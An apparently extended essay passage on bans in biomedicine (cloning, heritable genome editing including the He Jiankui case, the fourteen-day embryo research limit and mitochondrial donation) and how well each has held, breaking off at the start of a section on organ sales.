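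The Charter is as hard to amend as the EU treaties, which every member state has to approve. Its reach is much shorter than its wording suggests, though. It binds the EU's own institutions, and it binds member states only when they implement EU law. A doctor who cloned a child in a member state without a cloning statute would not be committing a crime under the Charter. (The EU later used the same technique of naming forbidden acts for certain uses of AI.)

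The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members, produced a treaty aimed directly at national law. Its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, two months after the news about Dolly. Article 13 allows interventions in the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. Article 18 prohibits creating embryos for research. A protocol of January 1998 bans, without exception, any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear genes, which avoids the German problem with mitochondrial DNA. Its preamble calls the deliberate creation of genetically identical people contrary to human dignity.

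Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia never signed the Convention, and Italy and Poland signed but had not completed ratification by 2025. British governments found it too strict because British law lets scientists create embryos for research under licence. Many German critics found it too lax, mainly because it permits some research on people who cannot consent, a sensitive matter in a country where doctors had experimented on prisoners and disabled people under National Socialism. Only states that have signed the Convention can join its protocol on cloning, so the protocol does not oblige Germany or the United Kingdom to forbid cloning, although both do so in their own law.

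A member can also leave the Convention by giving a few months' notice. The Convention still constrains a parliament more than a statute would, because repealing the national ban while remaining a member would breach international law. Individuals cannot sue under the Convention in the European Court of Human Rights, which can only give advisory opinions on how to interpret the Convention.

### Laser games and stem cell patents

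The Court of Justice of the European Union has to apply dignity in countries that understand it differently. *Omega* (2004) concerned a "laserdrome" in Bonn where customers fired laser guns at sensors on one another's jackets. The city had banned games that simulated killing, on the ground that they violated human dignity. The German operator used equipment from a British company, whose games were legal in Britain, and complained that the ban restricted trade in services between member states.

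The Court upheld the ban. It said that respect for dignity is a general principle of EU law and that a member state may protect it even if other states do not share its view. The ruling therefore allowed Germany to ban the game without requiring Britain to do the same. But the judges treated dignity as a reason for restricting trade that had to pass a test of proportionality, which the German court refuses to apply under Article 1. They found that the ban went no further than necessary because the city had forbidden only the version in which players shot at people.

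In the patent cases, courts faced the harder question of what an embryo is. The EU's Biotechnology Directive of 1998 bars patents on processes for cloning human beings or changing the human germ line, and on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". Without a patent, an inventor can't stop competitors from using the invention, which makes the work less attractive to investors but doesn't change whether it is legal.

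Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist in Bonn, held a German patent on nerve cells that he made from embryonic stem cells and hoped to use against diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace challenged it. In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), the Court of Justice inferred from the Directive that lawmakers had meant to exclude patents wherever they could affect respect for human dignity, so it defined "embryo" broadly. The term covered every fertilised human egg, every egg that had received the nucleus of a mature cell, as in cloning, and every parthenote, an unfertilised egg stimulated to divide, because the judges thought that all of these could begin the development of a human being. They also ruled out patents on any invention that depended on someone having destroyed an embryo, however long ago.

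Brüstle had been the first scientist in Germany to receive permission to import embryonic stem cells under the Stem Cell Act. He could therefore lawfully use the cells for research in Bonn, but under EU law, patenting the results would violate human dignity. The inconsistency is understandable, since a state may tolerate something without rewarding it. In 2012 the German Federal Court of Justice let him keep a narrower patent that excluded cells obtained by destroying embryos.

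In *International Stem Cell Corporation* (2014), the Court of Justice retreated from its 2011 position. The company wanted British patents on stem cells from parthenotes. It argued that a human parthenote always stops developing because it lacks the paternal genes needed to form the placenta and other supporting tissue. The Court held that an unfertilised egg that has begun to divide counts as an embryo only if it has the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being", which national courts must judge by current scientific knowledge. The Court explained that the evidence before it in 2011 had suggested that parthenotes had this capacity.

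The Directive's wording did not change between the two cases, but its exclusion narrowed because the Court learned more about parthenotes and applied a more demanding test. A named prohibition is therefore less fixed than it appears, because its scope can change with the meaning of its nouns even if the text is hard to amend. Cloned embryos are still within the 2011 definition. But a company could disable a gene in the nucleus before transferring it, so that the resulting embryo could never form a placenta, and then claim that the embryo had no inherent capacity to become a human being.

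## The ban on heritable genome editing

Governments began to forbid heritable changes to human DNA long before anyone could make them reliably. Germany did so in 1990, and Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention followed in 1997. Like most bans on cloning, these were pre-emptive and rested on similar concerns about dignity and risk. Nobody is known to have cloned a child, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of children whose genes he had edited.

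### The dignity argument

UNESCO was less certain about editing than about cloning. Its 1997 declaration, which calls the human genome the heritage of humanity only "in a symbolic sense", rules out reproductive cloning. On editing, Article 24 says only that UNESCO's bioethics committee should advise on practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions", meaning changes that later generations would inherit.

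Both sides can find support in the declaration. Article 2 warns against reducing people to their genetic characteristics, which counts against choosing a child for its genes. But Article 3 states that the genome naturally evolves and mutates, so it is hard to argue that dignity requires leaving it unchanged. Article 12 adds that applications of genetic research should seek to relieve suffering, which is what parents with an inherited disease want.

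The philosophical case against cloning also applies only partly to editing. The President's Council on Bioethics objected that parents who clone choose a child's whole genome. Parents who correct one harmful mutation choose very little of it. Even Habermas accepted that parents might in principle use editing to prevent a grave disease, because they could reasonably assume the child would agree. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against designer babies and weakest against preventing disease, the use that has the most public sympathy. Supporters of a complete ban answer that clinics which edit for disease will go on to edit for height or intelligence. This prediction is plausible, since companies already screen embryos for both traits.

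Safety is in one respect a stronger reason to ban heritable editing than to ban cloning. A clone's genome has already supported one life, whereas an edited child could pass a new genetic error to its descendants.

### CRISPR lowers the cost

Before 2012, breaking the ban would have required tools that hardly anyone could use well. That year Jennifer Doudna's laboratory in Berkeley showed that CRISPR, a defence system found in bacteria, could serve as a general gene-editing tool. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, where the enzyme cuts. The cell then changes or disables the gene as it repairs the cut.

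In 2015 Junjiu Huang, a stem cell researcher in Guangzhou, reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos. It "was so easy", according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018). A fertility clinic already has embryos and people who know how to handle them, so editing adds a fairly easy step to a routine treatment, whereas cloning can't be added to one in this way.

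### What He Jiankui did

China's rules in 2018 prohibited making gene-edited babies but provided hardly any punishment for it. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) describes two sets of rules. Ethics guidelines from 2003 allowed scientists to edit embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but not to place them in a womb. They contained no penalties. Health ministry rules from 2001 barred genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. A clinic that broke the ministry's rules faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,300. The criminal code had no offence of making edited babies.

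He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and set out to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to infect immune cells. The clinic would wash the virus out of the sperm before fertilisation, so the fathers would not infect the children. According to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019), he wanted to protect the children from infection later in life and so spare them the stigma their fathers had suffered. Cheaper and safer ways to avoid HIV already existed.

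*Making sense of it all* quotes the findings of the official Chinese investigation. Investigators said He Jiankui forged ethical review papers and had other people give blood in place of the participants, because people with HIV were not allowed fertility treatment. They published no evidence for these charges. The ethics application carried seven signatures, but the hospital named on it said its committee had never met to discuss the project.

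Twin girls were born in October 2018. By He Jiankui's own data, only one had edits in both copies of the gene, so the other had faced the risks of editing without the intended protection against HIV. A second woman in the trial was pregnant by then, and the court later counted three births.

### How the breach came to light

In early November 2018, after the births, He Jiankui posted a description of his experiment in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials, where the journalist Antonio Regalado found it. On 25 November, MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) revealed the trial, two days before an international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. The Associated Press already had its own stories about the project. AP's *Global exclusive on one of the most important and controversial claims* recounts that its editors published them that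 night because they knew the news could not wait. The Chinese authorities announced an investigation only after these reports.

Many people had known or suspected earlier what He Jiankui was doing. Ryan Ferrell, who handled his publicity, listed about sixty such outsiders. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent more than half an hour explaining to him why the plan was wrong and assumed that he had talked him out of it. As far as anyone has reported, none of the sixty alerted the Chinese authorities. The geneticist George Church believes that the government knew all along, but his only evidence is that China watches its citizens closely and that He Jiankui was not very secretive.

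The world would probably have learned of the births a few months later even if He Jiankui had not posted the entry, because he and Ferrell planned to announce them a month or two after the summit, together with a scientific paper. He wanted recognition, and in his ethics application he predicted that the work would be the greatest achievement since IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize.

It is harder to guess what would have happened if he had wanted to keep the births secret for good. One of the sixty might have talked, though none had gone public in the seven months after he told several of them about the pregnancy. The parents had a strong reason to stay silent because the fathers had HIV. No routine medical test would have identified the girls as edited. If a clinic one day changes a harmful mutation back to the usual sequence, even a test of the child's whole genome may show no sign of the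 edit. A genetic test would identify a clone more easily.

A business that operates quietly is therefore harder to catch than a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize. He Jiankui was also considering a business. In 2017 he asked an American consultant to find investors for "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand. A year later he discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who had gone to Mexico to carry out a mitochondrial donation that the United States did not allow.

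### The sentence and the new crime

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that one collaborator received two years in prison and another a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court convicted all three of illegal medical practice, partly because none was qualified as a doctor. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* notes that the maximum sentence for similar conduct was ten years in Britain and twenty in France.

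China then created a specific offence, in force since 1 March 2021, of implanting "genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies" (translation from Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*). The maximum penalty is seven years in prison, according to China Daily. Prosecutors no longer need to rely on the offender's lack of a medical licence. The offence also covers cloning, although the scandal did not involve it.

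The law has made punishment more severe without making violations much easier to detect. Li (2026) warns in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* that evidence is hard to collect because the experiments are so specialised, and that several government departments share oversight, which can leave gaps.

### From "never" to "not until safe"

The Oviedo Convention prohibits any deliberate heritable change, however safe. The scientists who organised the first international summit, held in Washington in 2015, took a less strict position. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) records their statement that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" the safety issues were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

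In 2017 a committee of the American National Academies went further and concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He Jiankui's work as irresponsible, but thought that heritable editing "could become acceptable" and that it was time to define a pathway to trials. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) listed their conditions, which included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and no reasonable alternatives. The organisers no longer asked for societal consensus, only for "attention to societal effects", and expected countries to reach different policies. The third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

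Dropping the requirement for consensus mattered more than the change in tone. Under that requirement, people who objected on grounds of dignity could have withheld their agreement even after editing became safe.

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, thinks that scientific leaders contributed to the scandal by failing to draw a clear enough line. He Jiankui did tell the Hong Kong organisers that he had complied with all the criteria. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped write the 2017 report, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. Chinese investigators found that he had assembled his team in June 2016, months before the report, which partly supports her view. But he applied for ethics approval about a month after the report appeared, so it may still have given him a justification.

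In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations took a harder line. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) cites unsolved safety problems and the lack of a compelling medical need or ethical consensus. The organisations wanted stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for people who break them, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. Denying rewards might well have deterred He Jiankui. The organisations also had an interest in a ban, because many of their members develop treatments that edit a patient's body cells, and another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments. Their safety claims may still be right, and a ban is more likely to last when part of an industry wants it.

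It is less clear when their moratorium would end. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) says that editing must stay off-limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations. Gathering that evidence in monkeys alone could take more than ten years. The paper also describes heritable changes made outside legitimate medical oversight as a threat to human dignity, which leaves open whether changes made under such oversight would threaten it too. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) argues against any use for "at least the next 10 years", which, taken literally, moves the end date from 2035 to 2036. A moratorium that keeps being extended avoids the ETC Group's old complaint about bans with an end date, but becomes hard to distinguish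 from a permanent ban.

Some academics want to make dignity the main ground for the ban again. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) reports that a summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the same month as the moratorium call, ended with a proposal for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity.

### Companies and customers

Investors began to back embryo editing openly in 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American start-ups, Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. Origin's scientists test whether their editing tools can correct disease mutations in stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie calls this "the very first step". None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

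Their tools are better than the one He Jiankui used. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which has caused large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer form, changes a single letter. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports on two studies that used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist not involved in the studies, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a "non-starter" but now thinks treatment might become possible. Scientists still see significant obstacles.

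One couple's experience shows why there is demand for heritable genome editing. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband Asaf got an embryo without the mutation, but they lost the pregnancy. They have since donated three embryos with the mutation to Origin and invested in the company.

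The organisations behind the moratorium say there is no compelling medical need for heritable editing, and for most couples they are probably right. On average, half of the embryos of a couple like the Ezras do not carry the mutation, so doctors can select one of those instead of editing. But selection fails when a couple produces too few embryos, and in rare cases every embryo will be affected. Editing would help these people, though they may be too few to support a business. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, suspects that the companies' real aim is "baby improvement". Tie denies this and says she only wants to help people have healthy children.

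American law blocks them for now. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves a heritably edited embryo. The ban is a clause in the annual spending law and lapses unless Congress renews it. Tie hopes that Origin's data will persuade Congress to drop it. An objection based on risk is much easier to answer with data than one based on dignity.

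### The South African guidelines

In 2024 South Africa's health department published research ethics guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing, including medical justification, informed consent, strict oversight and long-term monitoring. The philosopher Françoise Baylis and Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society argued that the guidelines appeared to make South Africa the first country to expressly permit heritable editing.

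The country's National Health Act, however, prohibits reproductive cloning and defines it so broadly, as manipulating genetic material in order to reproduce a human being, that the ban seems to cover edited embryos too. Defenders of the guidelines can answer that parliament was thinking only of copying people. The guidelines cannot override a statute, and they require researchers to obey the law, so the dispute is about what the Act means. If the narrow reading prevailed, officials would have made edited children possible without a vote in parliament. No trial of heritable editing there has come to light.

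### Late 2026, compared with cloning

The ban on heritable genome editing has largely held, with one serious breach. Hunt counts 70 countries with laws against the practice, and no edited births have come to light apart from He Jiankui's three cases. China's law is stricter than it was in 2018, and implanting an edited embryo is now a crime there. The ban's moral basis looks less secure. Even in China, a 2024 ethics guideline treats the prohibition as provisional. Global Times reports that the guideline forbids clinical research "currently" and lists conditions for considering it later, including safety and a broad social consensus.

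The same laws often ban both cloning and editing, as in Germany, Switzerland and now China, but editing has much more public support. In a survey of 4,700 Chinese people that He Jiankui commissioned, more than 60 per cent favoured legalising heritable editing to treat or prevent disease. He Jiankui had an interest in the result, but MIT Technology Review reports that Pew polls found similar support in the United States. By contrast, hardly any Americans found human cloning acceptable after Dolly.

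Gene editing keeps improving because doctors use it on patients, whereas research cloning lost much of its medical purpose. In 2023 American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, and in 2025 doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a rare metabolic disorder. A ban on editing embryos will not stop that work, and most supporters of the ban would not want it to. Charo fears that clinics will open wherever the rules are loosest. They could use tools that other companies developed for lawful treatments, and they would find customers among couples for whom embryo selection has failed.

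## The fourteen-day limit on embryo research and mitochondrial donation

Since 1990 British law has forbidden scientists to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation, and most countries that allow embryo research have adopted the same limit. Unlike the outright bans on cloning and heritable editing, this limit allows a disputed practice up to a fixed point, so it is a good test of how long a compromise lasts once scientists have a reason to want a longer limit. In 2015 Britain also made an exception to a stricter rule, its ban on altering the DNA that children inherit, to help women with faulty mitochondria.

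### The Warnock committee

IVF gave scientists human embryos outside the body for the first time, and no British law covered them. In 1982 the government asked a committee of sixteen, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise on what the law should be. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a criminal penalty for keeping an embryo alive beyond fourteen days without transferring it to a woman. *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, credits the committee with the idea of a fourteen-day limit, but an American government advisory board had proposed one in 1979.

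The committee chose fourteen days because of the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears around the fifteenth day and marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will run. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, and most of its cells will become the placenta and other supporting tissue. Some people concluded that no individual exists before the streak appears, because the embryo could still become one person or two.

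*Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag* (Paternotte and Wendel, 2026), a reply by two Dutch members of parliament to questions about their embryo bill, reproduces an objection to this argument from senators of the SGP, a small Calvinist party. The senators said that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever observed an embryo split into twins, and that if one did, it might be a living individual reproducing asexually. The first point is weak, since identical twins exist and the membranes they share in the womb indicate roughly when they separated. The second is stronger, since a flatworm that can regrow from either half when cut in two was still one flatworm beforehand.

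Warnock's committee had biological reasons for the limit, but it conceded that development is continuous and that no single stage settles how people should treat an embryo. It also thought that only a precise limit would calm public anxiety. Warnock later defended setting the limit in days by saying that everybody can count to fourteen.

The committee gave the embryo a special status, lower than that of a child or an adult. Three of its members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and opponents stopped the bill only by using up the debating time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for five years, and in April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence.

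Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, no licence can allow a scientist to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after fourteen days, not counting time in a freezer, whichever comes first. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

In 1990 embryologists could keep a human embryo alive for only about a week, so the fourteen-day limit did not restrict their work. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, noted in 2017 that for more than 25 years scientists had had no prospect of keeping an embryo alive for fourteen days. Nobody could have broken the rule in that time, so the fact that it lasted until then is no better evidence of restraint than the absence of cloned children before 2013.

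### The limit begins to bind

In May 2016 two teams reported growing human embryos for twelve to thirteen days. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz led one in Cambridge, and Ali Brivanlou led the other at Rockefeller University in New York. An embryo in the womb starts to implant after about a week, and biologists had assumed that it needed signals from the mother to develop further. The teams let embryos attach to the bottom of a dish in a medium that Zernicka-Goetz's group had developed with mouse embryos. Without any maternal tissue, the embryos formed a cavity and several of the cell layers they would form in the womb.

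Both teams then stopped the experiments. The law required the Cambridge scientists to stop, but not the New York team, since neither federal nor New York law sets a limit. Brivanlou's group in New York was following professional guidelines, so this is one of the clearest cases of the rule stopping researchers who could otherwise have continued. It is unknown how much longer they could have kept the embryos alive. In 2019 two teams in China kept monkey embryos alive for about twenty days, so human embryos may also be able to survive in the lab some way past fourteen.

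Within a few years several official bodies wanted to relax the rule. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, removed growing embryos past fourteen days from its list of things scientists must not do. It suggested that specialist committees consider such experiments one at a time in countries where the law allows them and the public supports them, but it did not set a new limit. In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a limit of 28 days. The British fertility regulator proposed the same limit in late 2024.

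Supporters of a 28-day limit argue mainly that scientists can see little of the third and fourth weeks, which Bristows calls a "black box". Many miscarriages and birth defects begin then. Scientists can study later stages in tissue that women donate after abortions, but they rarely get tissue from the third and fourth weeks. Supporters also argue that a 28-day embryo has no nervous system capable of feeling pain.

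This reasoning sets the limit where scientists' need for embryos ends. Nothing happens on the twenty-eighth day that compares with the appearance of the primitive streak, and if someone found a use for embryos of 35 days, the same argument would support a 35-day limit. A defender can reply that the absence of pain is also a moral marker, but because it lasts some weeks longer, it would justify a limit well past 28 days, which few of the bodies proposing change have asked for.

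Most embryo research stops well short of either number. RMF24's *Odkryto gen kluczowy dla rozwoju ludzkiego embrionu* describes a study in which scientists in Cambridge switched off the NANOG gene and found that the embryos could not then form the cells that become the body. They destroyed the embryos within six and a half days.

### Late 2026 in Britain and the Netherlands

The British limit was still fourteen days in late 2026, and only Parliament can change it. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, laboratories now destroy some embryos on the fourteenth day because the law requires it. The Council has been reviewing the rule and planned to publish its final report in the autumn of 2026. It gathered more than a hundred people, broadly representative of the population, for a "Citizens' Summit". Its *Public dialogue* presents fictional conversations about three possible futures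 for the rule, including one in which a father and daughter discuss embryo research and their Christian faith. The Council says it wants to map the options for the government and does not favour any of them.

The Dutch parliament kept the fourteen-day limit but relaxed a different restriction. Since 2002 Dutch scientists had been allowed to study embryos left over from IVF but not to create embryos for research. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted 38 to 35 to lift that ban (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). The Christian parties ChristenUnie and SGP regarded this as violating the sanctity of life. Ilse Bezaan, a senator for the far-right PVV, called it "morally reprehensible" and warned of a sliding scale. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) adds that scientists may not place the new embryos in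 a womb, and that cloning a child and making heritable changes remain illegal.

Paternotte and Wendel argued that leftover embryos are useless for some questions because they are usually five days old. By then the embryo has switched on its own genes, and the errors in cell division that cause many miscarriages have already occurred. Researchers also want to test whether eggs and sperm grown from stem cells work properly, which requires fertilising an egg. Such eggs and sperm might one day help people who became infertile after childhood cancer. Under the new law, a national committee must approve each project and be satisfied that no other method would answer the question. It may approve experiments that edit an embryo's genes, provided nobody uses the embryo to start a pregnancy.

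The SGP's senators asked whether legislators should always take the safest path when human dignity is at stake, and whether a compromise over dignity would have consequences for everyone. The sponsors, Paternotte and Wendel, answered that the law took dignity seriously by setting limits and requiring independent review. They also argued that research protects patients and future children from untested treatments. The SGP holds that an embryo's worth may not be traded for such benefits. The sponsors think an embryo deserves more protection as it develops, but that important medical aims can override this protection.

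The Dutch ban on creating embryos was meant to be temporary. Paternotte and Bevers (2025) still called it a "temporary ban" in *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet*, the text that went to the Senate, 23 years after parliament passed the ban. Its long duration counts against the ETC Group's dismissal of temporary bans. But the label eventually helped supporters of research, who could present the change as completing what parliament had always intended. According to *Niederlande*, a German report on the vote, the old rule remains in force until a date set by royal decree, when the new law takes effect.

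### Embryo models

In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel published a stem cell model that looked much like a fourteen-day human embryo. Such models let scientists study some of the forbidden period without using an embryo.

The fourteen-day limit is hard to apply to stem cell-based embryo models. Days since fertilisation can't be counted if there was no fertilisation, and a model may skip early stages and reach the equivalent of the second week in a few days. The Nuffield Council considers models to be outside the present British rules. Scientists working with models follow a voluntary code that the University of Cambridge's reproduction network and the Progress Educational Trust published in 2024. Sandy Starr, the trust's deputy director, said in its *Governance and law reform proposals for stem cell based embryo models* that getting the code working was a more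 immediate priority than changing the law.

Australia has the opposite problem. It also has a fourteen-day limit, but its law defines an embryo broadly enough to include anything with a human genome that starts organised development and could reach the primitive streak stage. The Australian regulator decided that some embryo models met this definition, so scientists needed an embryo research licence to make them. The Nuffield Council says that this interpretation has effectively halted the research there. The broad definition avoided the gap that opened in Britain, but it also restricted a technique that most Australian legislators had never heard of.

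The Council wants British law to state that models are not embryos. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, it also wants to forbid anyone to transfer a model to the womb of a woman or an animal, or to develop one that could feel pain or be aware. This is reasonable for today's models. In 2023 a Chinese team transferred models of monkey embryos to eight monkeys, and although three showed early signs of pregnancy, none developed a fetus. But scientists want models that resemble embryos as closely as possible, and the closer they get, the harder it is to explain why an embryo made from an egg needs a fourteen-day limit and a model does not. Trying to grow a model into a baby would be the decisive test, but the proposed ban would rightly prevent it.

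Stem-cell models of embryos may still reduce some of the pressure to extend the limit if they answer questions about the third and fourth weeks of development. They can't replace embryos in the research that the Dutch legalised because, as Paternotte and Wendel point out, the models never go through fertilisation.

### How mitochondrial donation works

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They carry 37 genes, separate from the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, and a child inherits them only from its mother. Faults in these genes can damage the brain, heart and muscles, and some affected children die in infancy. If a woman has a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondria, doctors can test her embryos and choose one with few faulty mitochondria. If nearly all of hers are faulty, there may be no such embryo.

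Mitochondrial donation gives a child mitochondria from a woman other than its mother. Doctors in Newcastle use a version called pronuclear transfer. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. For some hours afterwards, the DNA from the egg and the DNA from the sperm lie in separate packets called pronuclei. The doctors remove and discard the pronuclei from the donor's egg, then move the pronuclei from the mother's egg into it. The resulting embryo has the parents' nuclear DNA, and almost all its mitochondria come from the donor. If it develops normally, the doctors transfer it to the mother a few days later.

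The technique resembles the one that produced Dolly, but the child has a new mixture of its parents' genes and is nobody's copy. Two other moral objections do apply. The doctors create two fertilised eggs in order to use one, which people who give an embryo full human worth regard as killing. A girl born this way will also pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable. (A second version moves the mother's chromosomes before fertilisation and avoids the first objection, but not the second.)

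### The British exception

When Parliament revised the embryo law in 2008, it forbade doctors to place an embryo in a woman if anyone had altered its nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. But it let ministers propose regulations allowing an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. They did so in 2015, after several scientific reviews and a public consultation, and the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. Britain had never signed the Oviedo Convention, so opponents of the regulations could not argue that they would breach it.

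The government admitted that mitochondrial donation changed the germ line but denied that it was genetic modification, a term it reserved for changes to nuclear DNA. The distinction has some merit, because mitochondrial genes have little to do with appearance or character, and a child with a donor's mitochondria is hardly a designed child. Critics objected that the government had picked a definition to suit its conclusion. Ministers could have defended donation without that definition by saying openly that a heritable change was justified in this case.

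The exception allows mitochondrial donation only for women the regulator approves individually, and it can approve a woman only if her child would be at significant risk of serious disease. The regulator licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. John Zhang's team had already announced a birth using the technique in 2016, after he travelled to Mexico.

The Newcastle team published its first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. Of 22 women who began treatment by pronuclear transfer, eight became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and one was still pregnant. At birth, the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the children's blood ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent. Serious symptoms usually appear only at much higher levels, often around 80 per cent. All eight children were developing normally. A few had early health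 problems, which the doctors did not think the procedure had caused. One child had a disturbed heart rhythm that responded to treatment.

These are good results, but eight children are too few to show that the procedure is safe, and the oldest were still very young. The pronuclei always carry over a few faulty mitochondria, which can multiply. In a Greek trial of a similar technique for infertility, one of six children was born with between 30 and 60 per cent of its mother's mitochondrial DNA, even though the embryo had contained less than one per cent. The mothers in that trial did not have mitochondrial disease, so the child was not at risk from it. A woman who does have the disease can also avoid passing it on by using a donor's whole egg. Mitochondrial donation adds a genetic tie between mother and child, and people disagree about how much risk that tie is worth.

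Australia followed in 2022 with Maeve's Law, named after a girl with mitochondrial disease. Australia too needed an exception, because its law forbade embryos with genetic material from more than two people. Members of parliament voted by conscience rather than party. Australia moved more slowly than Britain, allowing research, training and a clinical trial first and leaving ordinary treatment for later regulations. In the United States, the clause in the annual spending law that blocks trials of embryo editing also blocks mitochondrial donation.

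### Did the limit hold?

Supporters of the fourteen-day limit see it as a lasting success that allowed embryo research to go ahead, and it is respected enough that peers have cited Warnock in a House of Lords debate on superintelligence. The parliamentary votes support this view. The House of Commons was ready to stop all embryo research in 1985, but in 1990 it accepted the research with a licensing body and a firm limit. The campaign had also changed minds, so the limit doesn't explain the whole shift, but a promise to stop at fourteen days was something doubtful members could defend to their voters.

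Sceptics answer that the promise was easy to make, because scientists gave up nothing for 26 years. Once they could reach the limit, their own international society stopped treating it as a prohibition within five years. When the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced its review, its director, Danielle Hamm, said that the fundamental ethical considerations "may be largely unchanged" since the Act, but that advances in science and changing social norms could affect how people weigh them. A sceptic will take this as an admission that the embryo's moral worth is the same as in 1990, and that the only change is that protecting it now means giving up more research.

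The years since 2016 have been the fairest test of the fourteen-day limit, and it has survived so far. Paternotte and Wendel knew of no European Union state that lets scientists go beyond fourteen days. The Dutch parliament kept the limit despite an official recommendation to extend it to 28 days. But there has been little pressure to change it, since few laboratories want embryos older than fourteen days and no patient is waiting for a treatment that depends on them. Legislators did make an exception wherever identifiable people stood to gain more directly, as with mitochondrial disease. Demand is therefore a better explanation for what changed than any general weakness of moral limits.

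The exceptions have not spread as quickly as opponents feared. More than ten years after the British vote on mitochondrial donation, starting a pregnancy with an embryo with edited nuclear genes is still a crime there. The Dutch sponsors made the same distinction between research and reproduction.

An extension to 28 days would fit Warnock's reasoning better than it would fit a dignity-based ban. Her committee weighed the embryo's special status against the benefits of research, so greater benefits could justify a later limit. Warnock herself was still wary of changing the number. After the experiments of 2016, she argued that only a fixed limit can prevent a slippery slope. She was partly worried that opponents who had been told scientists would stop at fourteen days would have little reason to believe the same promise about 28.

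## The ban on selling human organs

Many thousands of patients are waiting for a kidney, while hardly any are waiting for research on older embryos. Surgeons have transplanted kidneys since the 1950s, and a healthy person can usually live well with one kidney. Nearly every country still forbids selling them, so this ban shows how well a moral prohibition holds when sick people have a strong reason to break it.

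### How the ban spread

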